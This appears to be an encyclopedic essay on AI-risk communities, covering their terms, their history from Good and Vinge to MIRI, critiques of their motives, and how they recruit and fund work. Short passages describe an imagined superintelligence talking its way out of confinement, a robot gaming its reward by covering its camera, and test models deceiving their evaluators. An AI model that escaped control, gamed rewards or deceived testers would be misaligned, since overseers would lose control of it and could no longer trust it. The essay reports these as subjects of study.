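# The sociology of AI-risk communities and the consistency of their beliefs

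## What are AI-risk communities, and what would make their beliefs inconsistent?

AI-risk communities are overlapping groups of people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and who organise around that belief. They began to form among futurists in the 1990s and now include researchers at the largest AI companies, philosophers, donors, officials and street protesters. Many members also expect AI to do great good. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a technology that may destroy humanity but could also bring "unimaginable benefits in the far future". Critics see holding both expectations as a sign of confusion. Whether they are right depends on who holds which belief and on what "inconsistent" means.

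### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could draft a contract, plan an experiment and manage a warehouse as well as the people who do so now. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all such tasks. Neither term has a precise definition, so two people who argue about when AGI will arrive may have different events in mind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict long-run technological change, uses "AGI" explicitly without a very precise definition.

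The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for humans to foresee or control. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three elements in every careful account of it: superintelligence, acceleration (of computing power, say, or economic output) and a discontinuity, past which earlier experience is no guide. Eden also found that the word is used for two scenarios, one in which software overtakes humans and another in which humans merge with technology and become superintelligent. Accounts of the software scenario are often dystopian, while accounts of the merger are usually utopian, so a person who fears the first and wants the second can seem to both fear and want "the singularity".

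An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an asteroid that kills everyone and a worldwide dictatorship that no one can ever overthrow. Because people can survive some existential catastrophes, estimates of existential risk and extinction risk are not interchangeable. Members of AI-risk communities often state their estimate as P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone who says "my P(doom) is 10%" may not specify the date by which the catastrophe would happen, or whether the figure assumes that someone builds AGI.

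Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. If a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt learns to cover its camera, its makers have failed to align it. AI-risk communities worry about the same failure in a system too capable for anyone to switch off.

### Who belongs

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Some transhumanists pay a company to freeze their bodies after death, in the hope that later science will revive them. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, includes free-market libertarians, advocates of regulation and a Black liberation theology under the label. He also describes a strand of thought in which machine intelligence fulfils a cosmic destiny by making biological humans obsolete. Transhumanists who welcome that outcome expect the same future as the AI-risk communities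 but are not alarmed by it. Singularitarians expect the singularity and work to bring it about safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was a Singularitarian in 2000, when he co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky also started the website LessWrong in 2009. The rationalist community is the network that grew up around the site and its project of improving human reasoning. Members study probability theory and common errors of human judgement, and many regard AI as the problem on which good reasoning matters most. People who share much but not all of the outlook call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", which suggests that the community has no firm boundary.

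Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. One effective altruist may give a tenth of their income for malaria nets and have no view on AI, while another may join an AI company's safety team. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, has drawn many effective altruists from causes like malaria towards AI. A longtermist counts the generations who would never live if humanity died out, and so may rank a small cut in extinction risk above a large benefit to people alive today. People can fear AI without being longtermists, since extinction would also kill everyone now living. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the idea that all AI safety practitioners are committed to strong longtermism as one of the oversimplifications that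 thrive when people avoid debate.

Professional AI safety researchers work in companies, universities, non-profits and government institutes, where they try to align, test and monitor AI systems. The scope of their field is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, contrast a broad conception, which includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, with a narrow one, in which the field mainly concerns catastrophes from future systems. They defend the broad conception, but show that researchers who profess it often work and speak as if the narrow one were true. On the broad conception, a specialist in privacy or tamper-proof image recognition is an AI safety researcher, but may have no opinion about extinction and so fall outside the AI-risk communities.

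Campaigners press governments or companies for a pause, a ban or strict rules. Their methods include open letters and demonstrations outside company offices by groups such as PauseAI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one. This describes the shared forums, funders and reading lists fairly well, but it is a less reliable guide to what any given member believes.

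### Who stands outside

Accelerationists hold that AI development should go as fast as possible. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, has called people who warn of disaster naive or self-interested. But the two sides agree on how powerful the technology will be, so Fisher and Severini place them in a single camp, the "transformationalists", who assume that AGI is coming and will remake society. Hinton has attributed the difference between hopeful and fearful people to disposition and mood.

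Sceptics of AGI disagree with that whole camp. Some, like the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over many decades. Others make long-range predictions but reach a different conclusion. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, argues that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the steep middle of an S-curve, and flattens. "Sceptic" can also describe someone who is very alarmed about AI: Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reserves "AI safety skeptic" for a person who accepts the danger and doubts that anyone can make AI safe. Yampolskiy also describes many accomplished AI researchers as the wrong experts on the question, since skill at building AI is not skill at making it safe. A critic could likewise question whether the safety experts have shown that they have the relevant skill.

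AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and ask who is accountable for them. Many object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how separate AI ethics and AI safety research are. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, labelled each as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations were between authors of the same type, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set had a mixed record, though a single keyword from the other field's list was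 enough for that label.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Their method also shows why no account of these fields is neutral. They took all the ethics papers from that field's own peer-reviewed conferences, but AI safety had no such conferences of its own, so they took its papers from an earlier survey and from about 35 organisations and individuals they judged to belong to the field.

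People contest these borders because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the limits of a field determine who collaborates with whom, which concerns attract research effort, and whom governments treat as experts. One specialist interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said a conference meant for both fields leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Members also have their own reasons to blur the line, since being publicly known as a "rationalist" or "effective altruist" can be awkward after a scandal.

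### Epistemic community or social movement?

Sociologists and political scientists already have two categories for groups like these. An epistemic community is a network that shares values and ways of producing knowledge and seeks to influence policy. A social movement, as Diani defined it in *The Concept of Social Movement*, is a network of informal ties among people and organisations who share an identity and are engaged in a political or cultural conflict. *Epistemic Communities and Social Movements* (Dobusch and Quack, 2008) compares the two feature by feature, and the right-hand column extends that comparison to AI risk.

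| Feature | Epistemic community | Social movement | AI-risk communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Limited | Large | A small research core with a wider following |
| Boundaries | Relatively clear | Fuzzy | Fuzzy |
| Internal variety | Low | High | High, from company staff to protesters |
| Beliefs about causes | Agreed | Disputed or absent | Agreed that AI could be catastrophic; disputed how, and how likely |
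| Knowledge base | Shared | Not always shared | Shared among researchers and forum readers |
| Means | Facts and arguments | Persuasion, and pressure through action and framing | Papers, forecasts and advice; also open letters and protest |

Whether AI-risk communities count as an "epistemic community" depends on how strictly one defines the term. The political scientist Peter Haas, who developed the concept, required four things: shared values, shared beliefs about what causes what, shared standards for judging knowledge, and a common policy project. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop, 2011) sets out these criteria and notes that most later scholars have used the term loosely for any experts who give advice. Ahmed and colleagues require only shared values and shared methods, which AI-risk communities easily meet. It is doubtful that they meet Haas's definition, because prominent thinkers hold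 different beliefs about causes, which lead to different policies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, whereas Yudkowsky now argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will lead to extinction. Haas also had in mind professionals whose expertise others recognise, but AI safety developed much of its thinking outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts.

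The label "movement" is also hard to apply, because movements have opponents, and campaigners' opponents are the AI companies that employ many safety researchers.

A group can combine experts and activists. Dobusch and Quack studied Creative Commons, a project to write freer copyright licences, which began among American copyright lawyers and then attracted many free-culture activists. The activists spread the licences far faster than the lawyers could have, but their numbers threatened the project's respectability, so the organisation split its professional arm from its activist one. AI risk has a further reason to need both, because it has given rise to a risk movement, meaning a social movement organised around preventing a harm that is mostly still to come, as the campaign against nuclear war was. Because such a movement cannot point to victims of the disaster it fears, it needs experts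 to make the disaster credible and public pressure to make anybody act.

Outside observers apply two more labels, often as criticism. Catastrophism is the expectation that present trends will lead to sudden, irreversible disaster unless someone interrupts them. One example is the warning that global warming will push the ice sheets past a point of no return. Millenarianism is the belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, often preceded by upheaval. Unlike catastrophists, who may foresee only ruin, millenarians expect a new world to follow. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected Christ to return in 1844, are a standard example.

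### Four tests of consistency

A charge of inconsistency can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

Beliefs are logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true. For example, "superintelligence will certainly kill everyone" is inconsistent with "superintelligence will certainly make everyone immortal", but the two would be consistent if "certainly" were changed to "possibly". When people express beliefs as probabilities, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. Someone who gives a 60% chance to human extinction this century and a 60% chance to humanity surviving the century has made a mistake regardless of what happens.

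A person's beliefs are evaluatively inconsistent if their risk estimates do not support the priority they give a problem. Priority depends on how likely a disaster is, how much it would destroy, and how far effort can reduce its likelihood. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at one in a million from AI and one in a hundred from engineered pandemics, believes that the same effort would cut either risk by a tenth, and still calls AI more urgent. These claims do not contradict each other factually, but they imply that effort spent on pandemics prevents ten thousand times as much risk, so ranking AI first needs some other justification.

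A person's beliefs are practically inconsistent if what they do contradicts what they say they believe. For example, someone who says AI is certain to kill everyone by 2035 but puts savings into a pension they can't access until 2050 may be inconsistent. This test is hard to apply because people act on all their beliefs and wishes together. The pension makes sense if the saver actually thinks there is a 30% chance of surviving. A clear inconsistency would be evidence against the person's sincerity or willpower, but it would not change how likely the belief is to be true.

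A group merely disagrees if different members hold the conflicting beliefs. Suppose one member puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and another puts it at 95%. Their average is 50%, but a reporter who gave that as the group's view would misrepresent both of them. A critic who combined the first member's eagerness to build AGI with the second's demand for a ban would make the group look inconsistent, even though neither member holds both views.

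Majority voting can produce the same effect. Suppose three members vote on three claims: that AGI is near; that if AGI is near, governments should halt its development; and that governments should halt it. Anna accepts all three. Ben accepts only the first and Carla only the second, and each rejects the other two. Every member is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It does no harm in a loose network, where nobody has to defend the combined list, but it is a problem for an organisation that publishes the list as its own position.

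All four tests apply only to beliefs that people hold at the same time. Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and within a year had begun to worry that it would not be benevolent, but changing his mind did not make his beliefs inconsistent. Haas treated such revision as characteristic of epistemic communities, writing that members who met data that did not fit "would retract their advice or suspend judgement". Comparing an organisation's statements from different dates takes more care, because its published position can shift when people leave and others join, without anyone changing their mind.

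## How did hope for the singularity become alarm about AI?

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument behind most later hope and fear about AI. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

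The argument also depends on machines getting better at design at least as fast as the design work gets harder. If each generation were 10% better at design but the next improvement took twice as much work, each generation would take longer to design than the last, and there would be no explosion.

### Vinge and the race nobody can leave

The idea that acceleration would end in something strange predates Good. Fisher and Severini cite the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They say the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published the first statement that a technological singularity was inevitable, in 1983. Vinge said then that the technical route was unimportant and that nobody could yet predict it.

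Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge relied on three mechanisms. Computer hardware was improving exponentially and would eventually match the brain. Once anything smarter than a human existed, Good's intelligence explosion would follow. And competition would keep everyone working towards that point, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only lets someone else get there first. Fisher and Severini note that the claim about competition was new in 1993. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if smarter-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

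Vinge admitted to "rampant technological optimism" but complained that Good had ignored the disturbing part of his idea, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that people could keep such a machine confined, because a mind that thought a million times faster than they did would have years to compose "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also doubted that built-in rules would solve the problem, since rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and rivals would build the unrestricted version. Vinge therefore listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and added that it might not be the most frightening. He hoped that people could at least influence how the singularity began, for instance by putting more effort into joining human minds to computers. The paper already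 contains much of the later alarm, but it gave readers little reason to slow down, since rivals would overtake anyone who did.

### The Extropians and Kurzweil

The first organised group to take up these ideas was much more cheerful. In 1988 two graduate students in California, Max More and T. O. Morrow, started the journal *Extropy*, and from 1991 their followers, the Extropians, argued on an email list. The sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes described them in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). Their principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", the belief that free markets organise society better than states do. An Extropian who thought a technology dangerous had few remedies to propose, because the obvious one, regulation, conflicted with that belief. In a poll of the list in early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians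 or anarchists. On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017.

Some people in this circle expected humans to disappear and did not mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave the keynote at the Extropians' first conference in 1994, compared people to the second stage of a rocket, which falls away once it has done its work. Hughes reported that when anyone on the list raised the possibility of catastrophe, the others generally dismissed it as easy to fix or worth the risk.

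Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this as soon as he saw a draft. In *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), a mailing-list reply, he claimed to have had "the most worried outlook" of anyone in an earlier debate about self-replicating nanomachines that might consume the world. Neither man was neutral, as Hughes wanted transhumanism to move left and Yudkowsky was defending his friends and his institute. But both may be right, since Yudkowsky could have been very worried while most of the list was not.

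European transhumanists who disliked the Extropians' politics joined the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom organised in 1997. Its founding declaration, first published in 1999, says it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies wiped out intelligent life. Max More and other leading Extropians helped write the founding documents.

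The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the hopeful version its most ambitious theory, the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil concedes that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but he argues that each technology helps people build the next one, whose curve is steeper, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially. This answers critics like Theodore Modis only if a successor always arrives in time, and past successions don't guarantee that one will. Kurzweil extends the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge then, which would leave people with much less to fear from superintelligence because they would have become it.

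Alarm also came from outside the transhumanist movement. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots, unlike older weapons, could copy themselves, and that the world should give up research on them. Transhumanists counted Joy among their opponents.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

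Yudkowsky had started out extremely hopeful about the singularity. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in a mailing-list post, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). In the essay he proposed an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later recalled reasoning that a superintelligence would discover whatever is truly valuable and act on it, and that if nothing is truly valuable, there was nothing to lose. On this view, nobody has to design good goals into an AI, because a superintelligence would find them itself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring superintelligence about.

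Within a year Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence to supply the goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a mind beyond the human level would benefit the world, and described the design features that he thought would make it benevolent, or "Friendly". In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) traces the modern debate to this text. He writes that later writers have assumed that the first superintelligences will be either friendly or hostile, depending on their programmed goals, and that the result will be either the best or the worst imaginable. Someone who accepts this can be both hopeful and alarmed about the same machine, because the outcome depends on whether its makers solve a design problem. Pueyo argues that this assumption also turns a political danger into a technical one, because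 researchers ask how an AI can share its programmer's goals but not what competing firms would do to everyone else with an AI that obeyed them perfectly.

In 2001 Yudkowsky still wanted to press on. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), his account of why he stopped, describes several stages. At first he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but believed that the singularity was certain to go well if humanity survived. Then he accepted that someone had to design a Friendly AI, but did not feel that the attempt could fail, much as a teenager who skips the seat belt does not feel that a crash could kill. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everybody.

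Yudkowsky argued that very few of the possible designs for a powerful AI would be good for people, which he called "the smallness of the target". A builder who does not know how to find one of these designs is therefore counting on winning a lottery. Rivals told Yudkowsky that he could not be sure their designs would fail, and he replied that their ignorance was no evidence of safety. He resolved not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". This rule would have forbidden the first aeroplane. It makes sense only where failure would be both final and fairly likely. The likelihood depends on how small the target is, and Yudkowsky asserts in this essay that it is small but does not show it.

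Yudkowsky gave up writing code, but he still meant to build a Friendly AI once he knew how. In a comment on the essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, repeated Vinge's point about competition. He objected that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building a powerful one, so anyone who insisted on doing the safety work beforehand was unlikely to finish first. Another reader answered that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the destination is good.

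Yudkowsky's story of his conversion may not be fully reliable, because he wrote it six years later for a series of essays on clear thinking, and it neatly suits their lesson. Older documents confirm that he was impatient for the singularity in 1996 and concerned about AI design in 2001. They can't confirm that the argument about small targets changed his mind, rather than age, disappointment or the company he kept.

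### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) supported the change of priorities by arguing that people who want as many good future lives as possible should care more about avoiding extinction than about reaching the future quickly. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where philosophers could study human extinction as an academic subject. Oxford's prestige was valuable to people who shared Yudkowsky's concerns, because Yudkowsky had no degree and little standing among AI researchers.

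The Singularity Institute continued to promote the singularity, holding conferences called Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012. The speakers at the first, at Stanford University, included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as critics like the environmentalist Bill McKibben. People who came for Kurzweil's forecasts of exponential progress could also hear Yudkowsky warn that this progress might end in disaster.

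Yudkowsky was also trying to teach people to reason. In 2006 he began writing alongside the economist Robin Hanson for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog hosted by Bostrom's institute. The essays and their readers later moved to LessWrong. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* belongs to this series, and he ends it by saying that his training as a rationalist began when he saw his mistake about AI. Many readers therefore first met AI risk as an example of how a clever person can be disastrously wrong. This helps explain why the rationalist community treats the subject as a test of good reasoning, but it also means that newcomers learned the standards for judging Yudkowsky's argument from Yudkowsky himself.

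By about 2010 the institute had changed how it described its purpose. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". It handed the summits over to Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had co-founded, and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To most people "singularity" now meant Kurzweil's forecast, and the word sounded faintly religious. Fisher and Severini find that several thinkers dropped it for that reason but kept many of the assumptions behind it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a superintelligent machine might arise and threaten humanity, which brought the concern to executives and officials who had never heard of the Extropians.

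In these years, warning about AI mostly meant calling for research. When the journalist John Horgan later interviewed Yudkowsky for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky still doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long.

### A change of politics

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier has studied how transhumanists' visions of the future changed with their politics. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions. Libertarians imagined revolutionary change, while liberals imagined gradual evolution through the ethical use of enhancement. Conservatives aim to protect intelligence and civilisation over the long term by reducing existential risk. The Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association and Bostrom's Oxford institute fit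 these descriptions fairly well, in that order. But the older versions persisted after new ones appeared, and Kurzweil published another optimistic book in 2024.

In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) also identifies three ideas about who or what makes the future, drawing on mainly American sources from the 1960s onward. In the first, individuals remake themselves with technology. The second relies on markets to organize scattered knowledge, and the third adds up everybody's interests over the long run. Taillandier sees all three as descended from post-war liberalism, though they partly conflict.

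This suggests that one reason for the alarm was a change in values, which had little to do with new facts about machines. Two people could agree on every prediction in Vinge's paper and still disagree about whether to be alarmed. Someone who cares most about a person's freedom to upgrade can see a dangerous technology as a risk that individuals may choose to run, but someone who cares most about the total welfare of everyone who will ever live would say that no individual has the right to take that risk, because a single mistake could wipe out nearly all of that welfare.

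### Persuasion or strategy?

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, offers a less flattering explanation in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a draft chapter released as a working paper. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists of the late 1990s saw that their open enthusiasm for technology had become a liability. They first presented their projects as a humanitarian effort to save lives, then had more success by stressing danger and promising safety. Effective altruism, she argues, later brought the same programme to a wider public under the name of longtermism.

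Her central concept is inoculation, a term she takes from the media scholar Vincent Mosco, in which a promoter admits a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. People who warn that AI could kill everyone are hard to accuse of naive optimism. They also make AGI seem inevitable, so the public debates how to build it safely and forgets to ask whether anyone should build it.

Gleiberman has good evidence that the goals stayed the same. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the singularity was the most effective way to bring "the largest possible amount of real good" to the greatest number of people. Effective altruists later used similar language about charity. In 2015, a year after publishing a book about the dangers of AI, Bostrom said it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

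Gleiberman's main evidence that the change of tone was deliberate is Hughes's 2002 paper, which she calls an important strategy document. Hughes did think strategically. In a 2001 post, *Why democratic transhumanism*, he wrote that transhumanists "can reassure the public" by planning for the ill effects of technologies. The closing pages of *The Politics of Transhumanism* recommend government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed, and predict that democratic regulation would slow innovation in the short term but help it in the long term.

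But Hughes recommended reassuring the public through regulation, subsidies and a safety net for workers. He did not suggest telling people that AI might exterminate them, and he presented Joy, who had said something close to that, as part of the threat to transhumanism. Yudkowsky rejected the draft in January 2002, calling its political style "appallingly parochial", and he had already published *Creating Friendly AI* by then. Vinge had warned of extinction nine years before the strategy paper, and the World Transhumanist Association had done so three years before it. Hughes may have influenced the association, whose secretary he became, but the alarm cannot have originated with his paper.

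The donor appeals raise a similar difficulty. Gleiberman cites copies archived in December 2002, about when Yudkowsky says he realised that his old plans would have been fatal. The institute was still appealing to donors' hopes. A sincere change of mind that the website did not yet reflect, or a failure to update old pages, would explain this better than a plan to attract donors through fear.

The rival explanation is that arguments persuaded people. Yudkowsky's account partly supports it. He says he lost status among AGI researchers, who respected working programs and funded projects, when he admitted he was not ready to write code. He probably believed this, since he gave up status by saying it. But those researchers were a small circle, and the same belief later won him readers, donors and allies at Oxford.

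Inoculation is hard to test from published texts, because a sincere person who both wanted and feared superintelligence would write the same things as a cunning promoter. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a recent critical study, offers one way to tell them apart. It holds that transhumanists have faith that enhancement technologies will do more good than harm, so anyone who found the dangers greater would be going against the ideology. A promoter using inoculation should therefore stop before the warnings threaten the product. But since 2023 Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would indefinitely postpone the future he wanted in 1996. Bostrom, who wanted superintelligence built safely, is much closer to Gleiberman's description.

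Private letters and emails from about 1998 to 2005 would be better evidence. If transhumanists were calm among themselves and frightened only in front of donors and journalists, or discussed which fears would win support, Gleiberman would be largely right. If they worried first in private, where it brought them no respectability, the better explanation would be that they had been persuaded of the danger. Yudkowsky's surviving mailing-list posts suggest that he was persuaded, but he is only one person, and he knew that hundreds of people might read them.

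Changes in the alarm could also help show whether people were persuaded by an argument or are promoting something. People persuaded by an argument should worry less when one of its premises looks weaker, for example if AI systems turn out to adopt their makers' goals reliably. Promoters are likely to express more or less alarm depending on their audience. Researchers could compare what the same people told engineers, donors and officials in the same year. They could also check whether people who came to share the alarm without a transhumanist past, as Geoffrey Hinton did, give the same reasons as those who had one.

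Both explanations could hold at different stages. Yudkowsky may have fully believed his argument, while funders and universities adopted it because it made an odd subject respectable. Grant files and hiring records would show whether they favoured people who wanted AI built safely over equally worried people who did not want it built at all.

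## How do the communities recruit, fund and organise?

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton University, began to study how people who fear extinction from AI keep their community going. She had often come across them as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they seemed close-knit but outside the mainstream. By 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she thought the money could greatly increase the group's influence.

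In a 2024 paper in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday, Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy studied the social, intellectual and organisational practices that sustain what they call the "AI safety epistemic community". They described these practices at four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. At each site, they argue, members' moral convictions fuse with their claims to knowledge. For example, a student who believes both that preventing extinction matters enormously and that AGI could arrive within ten years may decide to work on AI safety, when either belief alone might not be enough to settle the choice.

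Ahmed and colleagues described one community qualitatively and deliberately left out neighbouring groups such as AI ethics, so they can't show which of these practices are unusual. Cancer researchers, for example, also have mentors, student societies and prizes. People who read the same forums and left unconvinced are also hard to find by studying the forums.

### From reading group to job

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads forum papers on safety in the evenings. (Whether such a job contradicts the student's beliefs is a separate question.)

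The *Anchorage Daily News* article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, paid many of the students who led them. The clubs taught machine learning and helped members find jobs in start-ups and non-profits. In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8, who took part in a 2026 workshop run by the MIT and Harvard groups, describes how such events take people from the reading groups and focus their interest by surrounding them with like-minded people.

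Mentoring programmes are the next step after the clubs. MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as three years earlier, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs newcomers to MATS for a first project and lists institutes and funders they can approach afterwards. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the field created this route itself because it began with no degrees in AI safety and no recognised credentials. Donors therefore had to fund people without the usual evidence of ability, and then pay for courses to train more.

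Researchers gain standing through the forums. To join the AI Alignment Forum, the more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that a professional job in alignment is not enough. This keeps discussion at a high level, but newcomers must win over people who already share the forum's way of thinking.

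Some members worry about what recruits learn. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but believe the conclusions anyway. In *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk*, another member recalls talks with roughly 75 fellows from five training programmes, mostly in AI governance. Some of these talks drifted towards questions as basic as how hard alignment is. *Now what?* pokes fun at the "pyramid scheme" argument that anyone who recruits two people has doubled their impact, pointing out that nobody would do the research if everyone recruited.

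People can also belong to these communities without accepting all of their ideas. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. These cases matter for the charge of inconsistency because someone who takes one conclusion from a mentor and another from a forum, without the premises of either, can easily end up with beliefs that don't fit together and may never notice.

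### Forecasts, papers and prizes

The sooner people expect AGI, the less time they think they have to act on the moral argument. Someone who expects it in thirty years can finish a doctorate first, while someone who expects it in two may feel that writing papers is a waste of time. Speaking to Transformer, Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, described that second attitude as "We can't be standing around writing."

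Ahmed has since taken this further in *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast episode whose summary describes the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". This could happen if alarming forecasts attract recruits who produce more forecasts, and the growing number of worried experts then makes the alarm look better founded. But a community that was right that time is short would also grow and sound urgent. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether forecasters change their minds when AI systems do something unexpected or when their colleagues change theirs.

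*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, examines how experimenters make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible through behavioural signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. An existence proof might be a single model that deceives its testers in a contrived situation. This shows that such deception is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Readers who think the stakes are enormous may reasonably act on the possibility alone, but they may also start to assume, without noticing, that the deception will happen.

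Prize competitions reach people whom the clubs and forums miss. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a contest for new considerations that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk, because it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its grants. Few foundations pay for criticism of their own views. However, Open Philanthropy chose the contest question, so a critic who thought it was a mistake to estimate such dates and probabilities would have had trouble entering.

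### Who has paid

The first money came from a few rich technologists, some of whom funded both warnings about AGI and attempts to build it. The investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, and Thiel became its first investor. According to Campos and Schiff, the sums grew sharply in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. That year Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others also promised $1 billion to found OpenAI.

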